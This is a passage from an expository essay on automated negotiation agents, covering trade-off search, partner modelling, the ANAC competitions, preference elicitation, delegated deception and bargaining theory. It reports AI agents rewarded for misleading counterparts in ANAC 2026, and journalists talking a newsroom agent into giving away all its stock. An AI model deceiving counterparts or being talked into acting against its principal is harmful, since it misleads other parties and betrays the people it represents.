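| Package worth 80 to the buyer | Similarity on delivery | Similarity on payment | Average | Supplier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 3, *p* = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| *d* = 4, *p* = 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 80 |

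The buyer therefore proposes *d* = 4, *p* = 4. This gives the supplier as much as its own last offer did, so the supplier accepts. The joint value rises from 85 to 160, and neither side has revealed anything except its offers.

The result depends on the weights. Suppose the buyer had assumed, as negotiators with fixed-pie bias do, that the supplier's priorities were the same as its own, with four-fifths of the weight on delivery. The similarity of *d* = 4, *p* = 4 would then have dropped to 0.15, and the buyer would have repeated its opening offer.

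Similarity also can't help if both sides ask for too much. No package in the table gives both more than 80 points, so two agents that each insisted on 95 would be stuck until one conceded.

In larger negotiations the agent can't list every package with a given score, so Faratin and colleagues use a random search. The search starts from the other side's offer and moves towards the agent's target score in small steps. At each step the agent generates a batch of random packages that are slightly better for its principal than the current package, and keeps the one most similar to the other side's offer. The average running time grows in proportion to the number of issues, but the method works only for additive scores.

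In their example, a car dealer offers a green car for £27,000 in ten weeks, and the customer asks for a yellow one for £21,000 immediately. The program generates three alternatives that are worth exactly as much to the dealer as the first offer, and picks a yellow car for £28,132 in five weeks. Compared with the first offer, the customer gets the colour they asked for and waits half as long, but pays £1,132 more. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the customer cares about price, which the dealer doesn't know.

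Faratin and colleagues tested the method on two agents negotiating over price, quality, time and a penalty. One put half its weight on quality and a tenth on price, and the other did the reverse. Knowing the order of the other side's priorities helped about as much as knowing the exact weights. When an agent had the other side's weights wrong, with values drawn at random, its offers were worse for that side than when it treated all the issues as equally important. A superficial search didn't help either, and often produced offers that the other side liked less than the previous one.

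They also ran full negotiations with a deadline of 20 rounds, scoring each side from 0 to 1. If the two sides wanted opposite things on every issue, the highest joint value their weights allowed was 1.6, and splitting every issue down the middle would have given 1.0. The best results came when both agents looked for trade-offs and lowered their targets only when talks stalled, but they needed 19 rounds. When one of them alternated between trade-offs and concessions, they reached a joint value of 1.27 in 14 rounds. An alternating agent and one that only conceded reached 1.08 in 12 rounds. These were single runs, so the exact figures mean little, but it makes sense that finding joint value takes more offers than meeting in the middle.

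### Estimating the other side's priorities

An agent can do better than equal weights if it learns from the offers it receives. A partner model estimates what the other side wants, and the simplest kind counts how often each issue changes between offers. Suppose the supplier's first three offers are *d* = 0, *d* = 1 and *d* = 2, all with *p* = 4. Delivery changed twice and payment never did, so the buyer infers that payment matters more to the supplier. The buyer can also count how often each option appears and assume that the supplier likes the frequent ones.

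Bayesian updating does the same with probabilities. The buyer starts with several guesses about the supplier's scoring formula and raises the probability of those that fit the supplier's offers. Jonker, Hindriks and colleagues (2012) explain in *Negotiating Agents* that this method assumes that the other side scores packages by a weighted sum over the issues, and that its offers start at its favourite package and get gradually worse for it as the deadline approaches.

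Suppose the buyer thinks it equally likely that the supplier cares four times as much about payment as about delivery, or the reverse. The buyer expects the supplier to give up about 5 points with each offer. If payment matters more, the three offers are worth 100, 95 and 90 to the supplier, as expected. If delivery matters more, they are worth 100, 80 and 60. If the buyer considers an offer with the expected score four times as likely as one that falls well short, the probability that payment matters more rises from 50 to 80 per cent after the second offer and to 94 per cent after the third.

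That conclusion depends on how fast the supplier is assumed to concede. A supplier that cared mostly about delivery but gave up 20 points at a time could have sent the same three offers.

The supplier can also mislead the buyer on purpose. It could hold delivery at *d* = 0 and offer *p* = 4, then 3, then 2. Either method would lead the buyer to conclude that delivery matters most to the supplier. The bluff carries no risk because the buyer won't accept any of these offers, which are worth 0, 5 and 10 points to it, when its BATNA is worth 35. Afterwards the supplier can present faster delivery as a big concession and ask for a lot in return.

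Even an honest supplier may make too few offers to reveal its preferences. Jonker and colleagues say that negotiations typically last about 5 to 30 moves, and that each bid reveals little. With thirty issues and five options on each, the agent would have to estimate 30 weights and 150 option scores from those few offers. It can do so only by assuming a lot about what preferences normally look like, for example that all buyers prefer lower prices.

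Even with a good estimate of the other side's preferences, an agent still has to decide who benefits from it. Jonker and colleagues propose a strategy that first responds in kind to the other side's last move, whether that was a concession or a selfish step. The agent then looks for a package that is better for the other side and no worse for its own principal. They considered letting the agent keep that extra value. But if both agents did so, each would treat the other's move as selfish and respond selfishly, and the talks would probably fail.

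### What the competition has measured

ANAC has compared such programs since 2010, when seven took part. By 2025 it had attracted more than 850 participants over 16 editions. In its standard format, two agents take turns making offers on a fixed list of issues. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), each agent's preferences are private and don't change during the negotiation, and every agent meets every other in the tournament. According to *Analysis of Learning Agents in Automated Negotiation*, agents in 2019 and 2020 knew only part of their own side's preferences, and from 2021 they could learn from earlier sessions.

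Partner modelling mattered less than one might expect. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researcher Dave de Jonge tried a strategy called MiCRO on the problems from four editions of the competition. MiCRO has no partner model and learns nothing, yet it outperformed the strongest agents that teams had submitted.

MiCRO ranks all packages by its own principal's score and offers the top one first. Each time the other side makes a new offer, it moves one place down its list. In the buyer and supplier example, a buyer using MiCRO would propose *d* = 4 with *p* = 0, then 1, 2 and 3, for scores of 100, 95, 90 and 85. A supplier using it would hold *p* = 4 and raise *d* in the same way. By the sixth offer at the latest, one of them would propose *d* = 4, *p* = 4, and the other would accept.

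So two programs that know nothing about each other can find the package with the highest joint value. Each side loses least by conceding on the issue it cares about least, which in this example is the issue the other side cares about most. De Jonge concluded that the classic ANAC problems have regularities that make them too easy. MiCRO may also need many offers when the list of packages is long. That matters little between programs but would exhaust a human negotiator.

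ANAC's supply-chain league, in which agents run factories and negotiate prices and quantities with several partners at once, shows a similar pattern. Aydoğan and colleagues report that in 2025, for the second year in a row, the winners relied on rules of thumb suited to the simulation rather than complex models of their partners. One of the winning agents mainly avoided losses. Progress also slowed. Since 2020, every finalist had been able to beat the previous year's winner, but the 2024 winner of the simpler track was still at the top in 2025.

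ANAC's rankings are a less direct guide to how much joint value the agents find, because competitors mainly try to score points for their own side. In 2022 the organisers also measured the sum of both sides' scores, according to *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes an agent entered that year. For the 2025 main league, judges looked at individual results and the distance from Nash's solution, but the published table gives only the agents' scores in their two roles and a final score. It does not show how far the deals were from the Pareto frontier.

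In the 2026 edition, the challenge was to exploit the weakness of partner models. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), agents earned points for misleading each other. In the organisers' example, Anna and Bart are dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best. If Anna pretends that bananas are her favourite too, she can "give them up" and ask for both the apples and the cherries in return.

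Each agent received a score for its deal, from 0 at its reservation value to 1 at its favourite package. The two agents also divided one extra point in proportion to how accurately each had estimated the other's preferences. Accuracy depended only on how well an estimate ranked the possible packages, not on the points it gave them. If one agent's estimate scored 0.8 for accuracy and the other's 0.4, the first agent got two-thirds of the extra point.

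This is a large reward for deception. A buyer that reached the 80-point deal in the running example would score (80 − 35) / (100 − 35), or about 0.69, for the deal itself, which is less than the extra point for deception. On the leaderboard of ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), which covers 25,600 negotiations, the leading agent had 5,154 points and the organisers' default agent had 1,245. Those totals combine points for bargaining and deception, so a high total doesn't mean that an agent created much joint value.

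### Agents compared with people

People are poor at this kind of search. Jonker and colleagues cite the psychologist Leigh Thompson's finding that fewer than 4 per cent of managers reached win-win outcomes when tested, and that people failed to notice half of the issues on which they agreed completely. Software can get better deals than people when it has a good model of the negotiation space, and Jonker and colleagues say researchers have replicated this result. In one of their tests, agents that used Bayesian partner models negotiated a job contract between an employer and an employee, with one compatible issue among several, and reached a deal close to the Pareto frontier.

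Once someone has listed the issues and filled in the scores, looking for trades is mostly calculation. This counts against the simple version of the claim that integrative deals are hard to automate.

The condition is strict, though. Jonker and colleagues add that agents also miss the best deals when they know too little about the subject or the other side. They were designing an assistant for human negotiators because they thought software alone could not handle emotions or the background knowledge a negotiation requires. Today's language models have far more of that knowledge than the programs of 2012 did.

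Success against other programs may not carry over to people either. *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?*, a review of agents tested with people, argues that people don't reliably follow the strategies that theory recommends. One of those agents, AutONA, haggled over price and quantity, and many of its negotiations with people never concluded. In ANAC's 2025 pilot, conference participants conducted 1,456 negotiations with agents. A full human-agent league followed in 2026, with winners named both for the deals their agents got and for how people rated those agents (ANAC, 2026).

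### Options that are not on the list

Every method described so far chooses from packages that somebody has already defined, so none of them could have produced a new option such as Follett's open window in the next room.

In *Designing Responsive and Deliberative Automated Negotiators* (1999), Faratin, Sierra and colleagues let agents add or remove issues while negotiating over network services, though some issues, such as price, had to stay. If a customer demanded a fast connection, the provider could add a term on how much data might be lost on the way. The agent would choose the extra issue, and the value for it, that most improved its own score.

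An agent couldn't use similarity to find an addition the other side would like, because the other side had not yet made any offer on that issue. The agents also needed to know the full list of issues from the start, so they chose terms from that list rather than inventing new ones.

Jennings and colleagues describe adding an issue as adding a dimension to the space of possible agreements. Their example is a car salesman who offers a year's free insurance to close a deal. A dealer's software could easily include insurance as an optional extra, but it's much harder to list in advance everything that might solve a customer's problem. The 2026 ANAC league avoided this difficulty by giving each agent a set of issues and a scoring function for them.

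Jonker and colleagues put this work before the bidding, in a joint exploration stage where the parties talk without making offers and try to expand the space of possible deals as much as they can. They expected people to do most of it, because people are better at seeing new connections between ideas. A language model can now use general knowledge about rooms and draughts to suggest opening another window. But a scoring table that gives Follett 100 points for "shut" and none for "open" doesn't record why she wanted the window shut, so the model couldn't use it to predict whether the suggestion would suit her.

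## Telling an agent what its principal wants

The seller of the used machine could give its agent one number, the lowest price it would take, and could get that number from the dealer's offer of $400. The buyer in the delivery and payment example would have to tell its agent how much each step of delivery speed and each delay in payment is worth, including how many days' delay in delivery would cancel out an extra month to pay. The buyer can't get that trade-off from an outside offer.

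The buyer's formula was short because every step on an issue had the same value. If the steps differ in value, the agent needs a separate score for every option. For thirty issues with five options each, it needs 30 weights and 150 scores from its principal, as many as it would have to estimate for the other side. It needs more if the issues interact.

Even a complete table can leave out what the principal ultimately wants, as with Follett's window. Binmore and Vulkan distinguish wanting something as a means from wanting it as an end, and advise designers to ask clients about their ends, which stay the same when the client learns something new. But they also warn that clients may not have thought about their basic preferences enough to state them, so the agent has to prompt them with suitable questions.

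### Two agents that know too little

Suppose the buyer and the supplier each tell their agent only that delivery and payment both matter. Each agent weights the two issues equally, at 12.5 points a step, so its scores still run from 0 to 100. On these scores the negotiation looks purely distributive, because every step that helps one side appears to hurt the other equally. The agents meet in the middle, at *d* = 2 and *p* = 2, and each principal gets 50 points instead of 80.

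The agents can't detect the loss by checking their own figures. To them, the middle is one of five equally good packages:

| Package | Score according to each agent | Real value to each principal |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0, *p* = 0 | 50 | 20 |
| *d* = 1, *p* = 1 | 50 | 35 |
| *d* = 2, *p* = 2 | 50 | 50 |
| *d* = 3, *p* = 3 | 50 | 65 |
| *d* = 4, *p* = 4 | 50 | 80 |

They would have recorded the same result if they had settled on slow delivery and late payment, even though each principal would have been better off with no deal, which is worth 35 points to each.

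One question to one principal could be enough to find the best deal here. If the buyer's agent learns that delivery matters more than payment, it can propose *d* = 4, *p* = 4. The supplier's agent, still using equal weights, scores this the same as the middle and has no reason to refuse.

### Why people are hard to question

Principals can't always readily say what they want. *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulties. Most designers had treated the principal's preferences as given, and Baarslag and colleagues thought this was one reason so few autonomous negotiators were in real use.

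People get tired of answering an agent's questions, which Baarslag and colleagues call elicitation fatigue. It is worst in matters people are reluctant to spend time on, such as what personal data a device may share. An agent that asked for all 180 numbers in the thirty-issue example would probably lose its principal's attention long before the end.

The answers also depend on how the agent asks. People may choose differently between the same outcomes depending on whether they think of them as gains or losses. In a negotiation, they often judge their result against what they believe the other side is getting. A buyer who was happy with 80 points might be less happy on hearing that the supplier got 90, and the agent could not predict this from the buyer's scores for delivery or payment.

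Whether people accept an agreement also depends partly on whether they lost face, whether the other side listened, and whether the talks laid a good foundation for future dealings. Moral objections matter too. Many people find it repugnant to exchange money for a bodily organ, so adding money to such a deal can make it worse in their eyes. An agent that scores each part of the deal separately and adds up the scores would get this wrong.

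Finally, someone has to decide what the issues are, and most people have no training in building formal models. A simple model that the principal understands may lead the agent to misjudge offers, while an accurate one may be too complicated for the principal to correct. Baarslag and colleagues suggest keeping two models, a detailed one for the agent's calculations and a simpler one for its conversations with the principal. They also expect experts to find work translating between the two, such as estate agents who would advise house-buying software on what matters in a house.

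### When another question is worth its cost

Since an agent can't ask everything, it needs a way to decide when to stop. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, proposed a rule based on what an answer is worth:

value of a question = average result expected after hearing the answer − result expected without asking

The agent asks a question only if this value is greater than the burden of asking, which includes the bother to the principal. If several questions qualify, it picks the one with the largest difference between the two.

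Their example is Alice, who belongs to a group of neighbours that trade energy. Her agent can offer a neighbour some of her battery capacity now, or some energy in 15 minutes. It can make both offers, one after the other, but only one deal can go through. The battery deal is worth 70 points to Alice, and the neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of accepting it. The later deal could be worth anything from 50 to 100 points, with an average of 75, and the neighbour has a 50 per cent chance of accepting it.

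If the agent doesn't ask Alice anything, it should offer the later deal first, because that deal is worth more on average, and fall back on the battery. It can expect 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 70 = 65.5 points.

The agent could instead ask Alice whether the later deal is worth more than 75 points to her. There are two possible answers, each with a probability of one half:

| Answer | Average value of the later deal | Best first offer | Expected result |
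|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 87.5 | Later deal | 71.75 |
| No | 62.5 | Battery | 62.25 |

The two results average 67 points, so asking the question would gain Alice an average of 67 − 65.5 = 1.5 points. If she would mind the interruption less than losing 1.5 points, the agent should ask.

Now suppose the battery deal is worth only 60 points. Even if Alice answers no, the later deal is worth 62.5 on average and should still come first. The question is then worth nothing, because neither answer would change what the agent does. An agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its principal will therefore waste questions.

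The same rule can be used to calculate how much the buyer's agent could have gained by asking a question in the delivery and payment example. Suppose the agent knows that one issue matters four times as much as the other but has no idea which, and expects the supplier to accept any of the five packages in the earlier table. Each package is then worth 50 points on average. If the agent asks which issue matters more, it can choose *d* = 4, *p* = 4 when the answer is delivery and *d* = 0, *p* = 0 when the answer is payment. It gets 80 points either way, so the question is worth 30 points. Asking whether the ratio is four to one or three to one would add nothing, because the agent would choose the same package.

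Baarslag and Kaisers tested the rule in simulated negotiations on three small problems from ANAC. An agent could ask whether a given package was worth more than a given score, and they varied the penalty for each question. At every penalty level, the rule did better than asking a fixed number of questions chosen to reduce the agent's uncertainty as much as possible. It also did significantly better than asking nothing, provided the penalty per question was less than 6 per cent of the best possible result. As the penalty rose, the agent asked fewer questions, and eventually none.

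The simulated principals always answered truthfully and had exact scores in mind, so the tests left out most of the difficulties that Baarslag and colleagues describe. The rule also needs a figure for how much each question bothers the principal, and Baarslag and Kaisers left finding that figure to later research. The rule considers only one question at a time because evaluating every possible series of questions would take too long.

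Preferences may also change after the agent has learned them. An agent that renews a household's energy contract for years based on one interview will end up pursuing goals the household no longer has. Baarslag and colleagues recommend checking back occasionally, again only when the expected benefit outweighs the effort of asking.

### Project Swap

A language model can talk with its principal in ordinary language instead of asking a list of prepared questions. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) gives some idea of how much it can learn this way. Anthropic employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each employee's Claude agent then pitched, haggled and struck deals with the other agents on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

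The possible gains came largely from differences in taste. If two people each prefer the other's book, a swap makes both better off, but their agents need enough information about their tastes to identify it.

To measure this knowledge, Anthropic had participants rank ten books by interest and compared their rankings with their agents'. Agents put 61 per cent of the pairs of books in the same order as their principals did. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent matched its principal on about 27, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing.

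Anthropic considers 61 per cent surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is much closer to guessing than to a perfect match. A swap also depends on the tastes of two people. If each agent has a 61 per cent chance of knowing which of two books its principal prefers, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if both guessed. The real agents may have done better than 37 per cent where one book was an obvious match and the other an obvious mistake.

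Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants, and much less because of how they traded. This supports the view that, in an integrative deal, bargaining is easier to automate than briefing the agent. However, Anthropic ran the experiment on its own staff, with little at stake. Five minutes was also a very short briefing, and people might well spend longer briefing an agent about a business contract than about a free book.

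Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the outcomes more than the instructions did. This agrees with Project Deal, where telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices. A better model might also infer more from the same conversation, but it would still have to guess at any tastes that never came up.

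### Principals who mislead their agents

Some principals make the problem worse by giving their agents false information, as users did in the MIT marketplace. A lie about a price limit can lose a good deal. When there are several issues, a lie can also make the agent's deal worse. If the buyer falsely tells its agent that late payment matters as much as fast delivery, the agent will again weight the two equally and reach a deal worth 50 points.

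Binmore and Vulkan's advice to be honest applies only to a well-designed agent. A principal cannot easily tell whether an agent is well designed, so some of the lying may be a reasonable precaution against an agent that concedes too much.

### Fairness and deception by proxy

Delegating a negotiation may also change how people want to treat the other side. Research on human representatives suggests that people are less fair when they act through someone else, perhaps because they feel more distant from the person affected. Drug companies, for example, prefer to use intermediaries when they raise a price sharply, and consumers are less angry when the increase comes through one.

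*Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four experiments that tested whether software has the same effect. Participants either made their own decisions or told an agent how to decide for them. Some experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. People usually offer 40 to 50 per cent and reject offers of around 20 per cent. Other experiments used the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the other player refuses, so fear of rejection can't explain a generous offer. There was also a negotiation task.

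People were fairer when they programmed an agent than when they acted for themselves, but less fair to someone represented by an agent than to someone they dealt with directly. When both sides use agents, these effects work against each other, and either could be stronger.

De Melo and colleagues suggested an explanation for the first effect. People who program an agent have to decide in advance how it should respond to every offer it might get, rather than just react to the one they receive. Comparing these cases encourages them to look for a consistent rule, and fairness is an obvious one. Economists had already found that people make more equal offers when they have to plan for every case in advance. However, earlier studies of agents gave mixed results, and in one negotiation experiment people were more demanding through an agent than in person.

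However, people may be more willing to use deception when an agent negotiates for them. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, asked 741 people to imagine an important negotiation, such as buying a house. Each person was asked either what they would do themselves or what they would program an agent to do. They rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). Deceptive tactics averaged 4.17 among people programming an agent and 3.86 among those negotiating for themselves.

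Among people negotiating for themselves, those with more experience were more willing to deceive, but experience made no significant difference among people programming an agent. A second study of 173 people found a similar gap, 4.00 against 3.74, but it was too small to be statistically significant in a sample of that size.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of de Melo and colleagues. Someone can want an even split and still tell an agent to hide their lowest acceptable price. Mell and colleagues' measure of deception covered outright lies, displays of negative emotion such as anger, and withholding information. People approved of withholding far more than of lying, with average ratings of 5.09 and 3.69. People in these two studies also described what they would authorize in an imaginary negotiation, which may differ from what they would do in a real one.

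In a third study, 190 people programmed an agent and then negotiated for ten minutes with another agent, which they believed represented another participant. They divided 20 items worth different amounts to each side. Some faced a tough agent that began by demanding nearly everything, and others faced a fair one. Afterwards they could change their own agent's instructions. Approval of deception fell from 4.30 to 3.99 among people who had met a fair agent and rose from 4.10 to 4.32 among those who had met a tough one. The rise alone was not significant, but the difference between the two groups was. Whether the agent was polite or rude made no reliable difference.

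Tough bargaining alone affected how much dishonesty the participants would allow. None of these agents lied or withheld information, so the participants were not copying deception they had just experienced. If tough bargaining has the same effect outside the laboratory, a market with many tough agents could gradually fill with deceptive ones.

Companies that build agents must decide how much of this to permit. Baarslag and colleagues point out that human lawyers have some licence to lie for their clients, and ask whether agents should have it too. They would hold principals responsible for the goals they set and the methods they allow. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

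### Letting an agent commit its principal

A principal may reasonably hesitate to let an agent close a deal alone. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists talked an agent in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

Baarslag and colleagues argue that an agent is more useful the more it can do without supervision, but that people are reluctant to give up control unless they understand how it reasons and what might happen. They recommend explaining the possible consequences in terms a non-specialist can follow. The agent's next move can stay unpredictable, which makes the agent harder for the other side to exploit, as long as its principal knows the range of possible results.

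When little is at stake, a guaranteed range of outcomes may be enough, like the price range Uber gave passengers before a ride. For higher stakes, Baarslag and colleagues suggest telling the principal the average of the worst few per cent of possible outcomes.

This kind of guarantee is easy to give when price is the only issue, but much harder when there are several. Suppose the buyer forbids its agent to accept any deal worth less than 35 points. An agent that wrongly weights the two issues equally will score the deal *d* = 0, *p* = 0 at 50 points and accept it, although it is worth only 20 to the buyer.

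The buyer could instead set a limit on each issue, such as delivery no slower than 2 and payment no earlier than 2. A program can check these limits without knowing any weights, and any deal that meets them gives the buyer at least 50 points. But the limits also rule out *d* = 4, *p* = 4, where the buyer pays early in return for fast delivery. Limits on separate issues therefore prevent some of the exchanges that make logrolling worthwhile.

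Another solution is for the agent to do most of the negotiating and bring possible agreements back to its principal. Baarslag and colleagues compare this with a union's negotiator, who can make deals only within certain margins and must otherwise consult the members. The buyer may be unable to say how many points delivery is worth, but will probably see at once that slow delivery with late payment is a bad deal. The agent would also learn from a refusal that delivery matters more than it had assumed. Each request for approval interrupts the principal, though, who may tire of the requests and start approving packages without reading them.

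## Why negotiators hide the information that would help both

Even a perfectly briefed agent would have to decide how much of its briefing to reveal. In the delivery and payment example, the buyer's agent needs to know that the supplier cares more about early payment than about slow delivery. But if the supplier revealed this, the supplier could no longer bluff that fast delivery was a big concession.

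The parties can't find a trade without revealing their priorities, but a party that reveals its own can be exploited. Lax and Sebenius called this the negotiator's dilemma.

### What exaggeration pays

Suppose the buyer and the supplier each announce which issues are very important to them. If only one side calls an issue very important, that side gets its way on it. If both do, they settle halfway between their positions.

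When both are honest, the buyer claims delivery, the supplier claims payment, and they settle on *d* = 4, *p* = 4, which gives each side 80 points. If the buyer exaggerates and claims payment as well, it still gets the fastest delivery, and the two split the difference on payment. That package, *d* = 4, *p* = 2, is worth 90 points to the buyer and 40 to the supplier. If both exaggerate, they meet in the middle on both issues and get 50 each. The table gives the buyer's score first.

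| | Supplier honest | Supplier exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer honest | 80 / 80 | 40 / 90 |
| Buyer exaggerates | 90 / 40 | 50 / 50 |

The buyer and supplier face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Exaggerating earns the buyer 10 extra points whether or not the supplier is honest.

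Negotiators can have a reason to hide their priorities even when they don't fear that the other side will do the same. In this example, a buyer that is certain of the supplier's honesty still gets 90 points by exaggerating and only 80 by telling the truth. It needs some other reason to give up the 10 points, such as a dislike of lying or the prospect of dealing with the same supplier again.

### When each side knows only its own limit

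Hidden information can do more damage when the parties don't know whether a deal is possible at all. The classic result concerns a single price. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller with one object and one buyer, under these conditions:

- Each party knows its own reservation value but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
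- Each value can fall anywhere within a known range, and the two ranges overlap, so a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain.
- Neither party minds risk, and each measures its gain in money.
- Either party can refuse to take part once it knows its own value, and no outsider adds money.

They proved that under these conditions no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object is sold whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither party can gain by changing only its own.

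The proof uses the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a neutral program could ask both parties for their true limits and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither party would gain by lying to the program, because it already does any pretending that would benefit that party. (Binmore and Vulkan's advice to be truthful with a well-designed agent rests on the same idea.) The proof therefore only needs to show that no procedure based on honest reports can work.

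To see why none can, suppose each limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and that one buyer's limit is $80 and another's is $81. The second buyer could report $80 and get the same deals at the same prices as the first, but each deal would be worth $1 more to it. To keep the second buyer honest, the procedure must leave it better off than the first by $1 times the chance of a deal. If every worthwhile deal goes through, that chance is 80 per cent, so the difference is 80 cents.

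Adding up these steps from $0 shows that a buyer with a limit of $80 must expect a gain of at least $32. Averaged over all possible buyers, this minimum is $16.67. The same argument applies to the seller, so the two together must expect at least $33.33 on average. But the average gain from trade, counting zero when no deal is worthwhile, is $16.67. An outsider would have to add an average of another $16.67 per negotiation to make honesty the best choice for both sides.

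The result applies to software as much as to people. Faster agents or a better-designed trading platform can't remove the loss, because it comes from what the parties know and want.

This result depends on the conditions, however. If everyone knows that the seller of the used machine will take $450 and the buyer will pay it, they can trade at $450. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the ranges overlap but each value can only be at one end of its range. The seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal. This stops working if the values in between have even a small chance of occurring. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption about how the parties value money and found that fully efficient trade is then sometimes possible.

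### How much a double auction loses

The theorem proves that some loss is unavoidable, and an auction that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied shows how large it can be. The buyer and the seller each name a price at the same time. They trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, and otherwise there is no deal.

Negotiators in this auction can expect to gain more by misstating their limits, even against an honest opponent. Suppose again that limits are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and the buyer's is $80. If the seller always names its true limit, the buyer can expect to gain $16 by bidding $80 and $21.33 by bidding $53.33. With the lower bid, the buyer loses some deals but gets a better price on the rest.

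When both sides allow for this, Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium with these prices:

buyer's bid = ⅔ × buyer's limit + $8.33

seller's ask = ⅔ × seller's limit + $25

A buyer with a limit of $80 bids $61.67. A seller with a limit of $40 asks for $51.67, and they trade at $56.67. But a seller with a limit of $60 asks the same buyer for $65, so they make no deal, although one would have been worth $20 to the pair. The bid reaches the ask only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's.

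The share of the possible gains that the auction captures can be worked out on a scale from 0 to 1, where a gap of *x* between the limits occurs with density 1 − *x*:

∫ from ¼ to 1 of *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* ÷ ∫ from 0 to 1 of *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 9/64 ÷ 1/6 = 27/32

So the parties get about 84 per cent of the possible gains. They miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any other procedure does better on average in this case.

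A fixed price is much simpler and comes fairly close. If a platform posts a price of $50 and each side can only accept or refuse, neither has any reason to lie, and they get 75 per cent of the possible gains. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a fixed price loses at most half of the gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. For a cheap item, that loss may be acceptable because it avoids haggling.

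### People who talk before they bid

In theory, a conversation before the auction can't overcome this limit, because the limit also applies to talking and then bidding. Economists call such conversation cheap talk, because the claims cost nothing to make and the other side can't check them. A buyer has a reason to say its maximum price is low whether or not it is.

But in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found that people who communicated before a double auction captured more of the gains from trade than any equilibrium in the theory allows, especially when they talked face to face. They used the conversation to agree on a single price that reflected both sides' limits.

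Once a pair has agreed to bid $70, neither has a reason to bid anything else, because a buyer who bids less loses the deal and one who bids more pays more. They can cheat earlier, when they tell each other their limits. A buyer with a limit of $80 who expects the price to be set halfway between the two stated limits could claim $70 and save $5. The experiment's results suggest that many people pass up at least some of this gain.

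In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared face-to-face conversation, written messages and no communication. As the title indicates, they tried to explain the differences by looking at how people disclose information and respond in kind. People tend to disclose more to those they trust, and a conversation gives them some basis for deciding whom to trust.

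The theorem is correct, but it assumes that everyone takes every chance to gain. Saran, in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, reconciled it with the experiments by assuming that a small share of players always reveal their true values and say they are keen to trade. In this model, the other players use the conversation to signal that they will bargain harder.

Honest players can also tempt others to exploit them. A buyer who expects a naive seller has more reason to bid low. In *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, Possajennikov and Saran (2018) ran an experiment to test whether this can make bargaining less efficient overall.

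People sometimes misstate their limits even when honesty would serve them better. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, gave bargainers a bonus for reaching a deal, the kind of outside money that Myerson and Satterthwaite ruled out. If the bonus is large enough, bidding one's true limit is the best strategy whatever the other side does, but people still shaded their bids. The cooperation that Valley and colleagues saw therefore probably came partly from the conversation itself, not just from a general preference for telling the truth.

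On 23 May 2016, eBay's German site began letting buyers and sellers attach messages to their price offers on the desktop site but not in the mobile app. In *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) used this difference to estimate the messages' effect. About 44 per cent of negotiations normally ended in a sale, and using messages raised the chance by 8 percentage points. The effect grew over the first four weeks, perhaps because users were learning to use the feature well. These were mostly strangers typing short notes, so even brief communication seems to keep some negotiations from failing. We can't tell from the higher sales rate how honest the notes were.

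These findings complicate the case for building agents out of game theory, because an agent that played the equilibrium perfectly would miss deals that two people could have reached by talking. But a less scrupulous agent could easily exploit one that disclosed its limit as freely as some of those people did.

### Limiting what each side can claim

When a negotiation covers several issues, designers have another way to discourage exaggeration. In the negotiator's dilemma, the lie was to call both issues very important. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proposed a rule that prevents this by limiting how many issues each side can call very important.

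Suppose the buyer and the supplier may each claim only one issue, and they meet in the middle on any issue that both or neither claim. If the supplier honestly claims payment, the buyer gets 80 points by honestly claiming delivery and 50 by also claiming payment. If the supplier dishonestly claims delivery, the buyer gets 50 by being honest and 20 by lying. Honesty is now the buyer's better choice in both cases.

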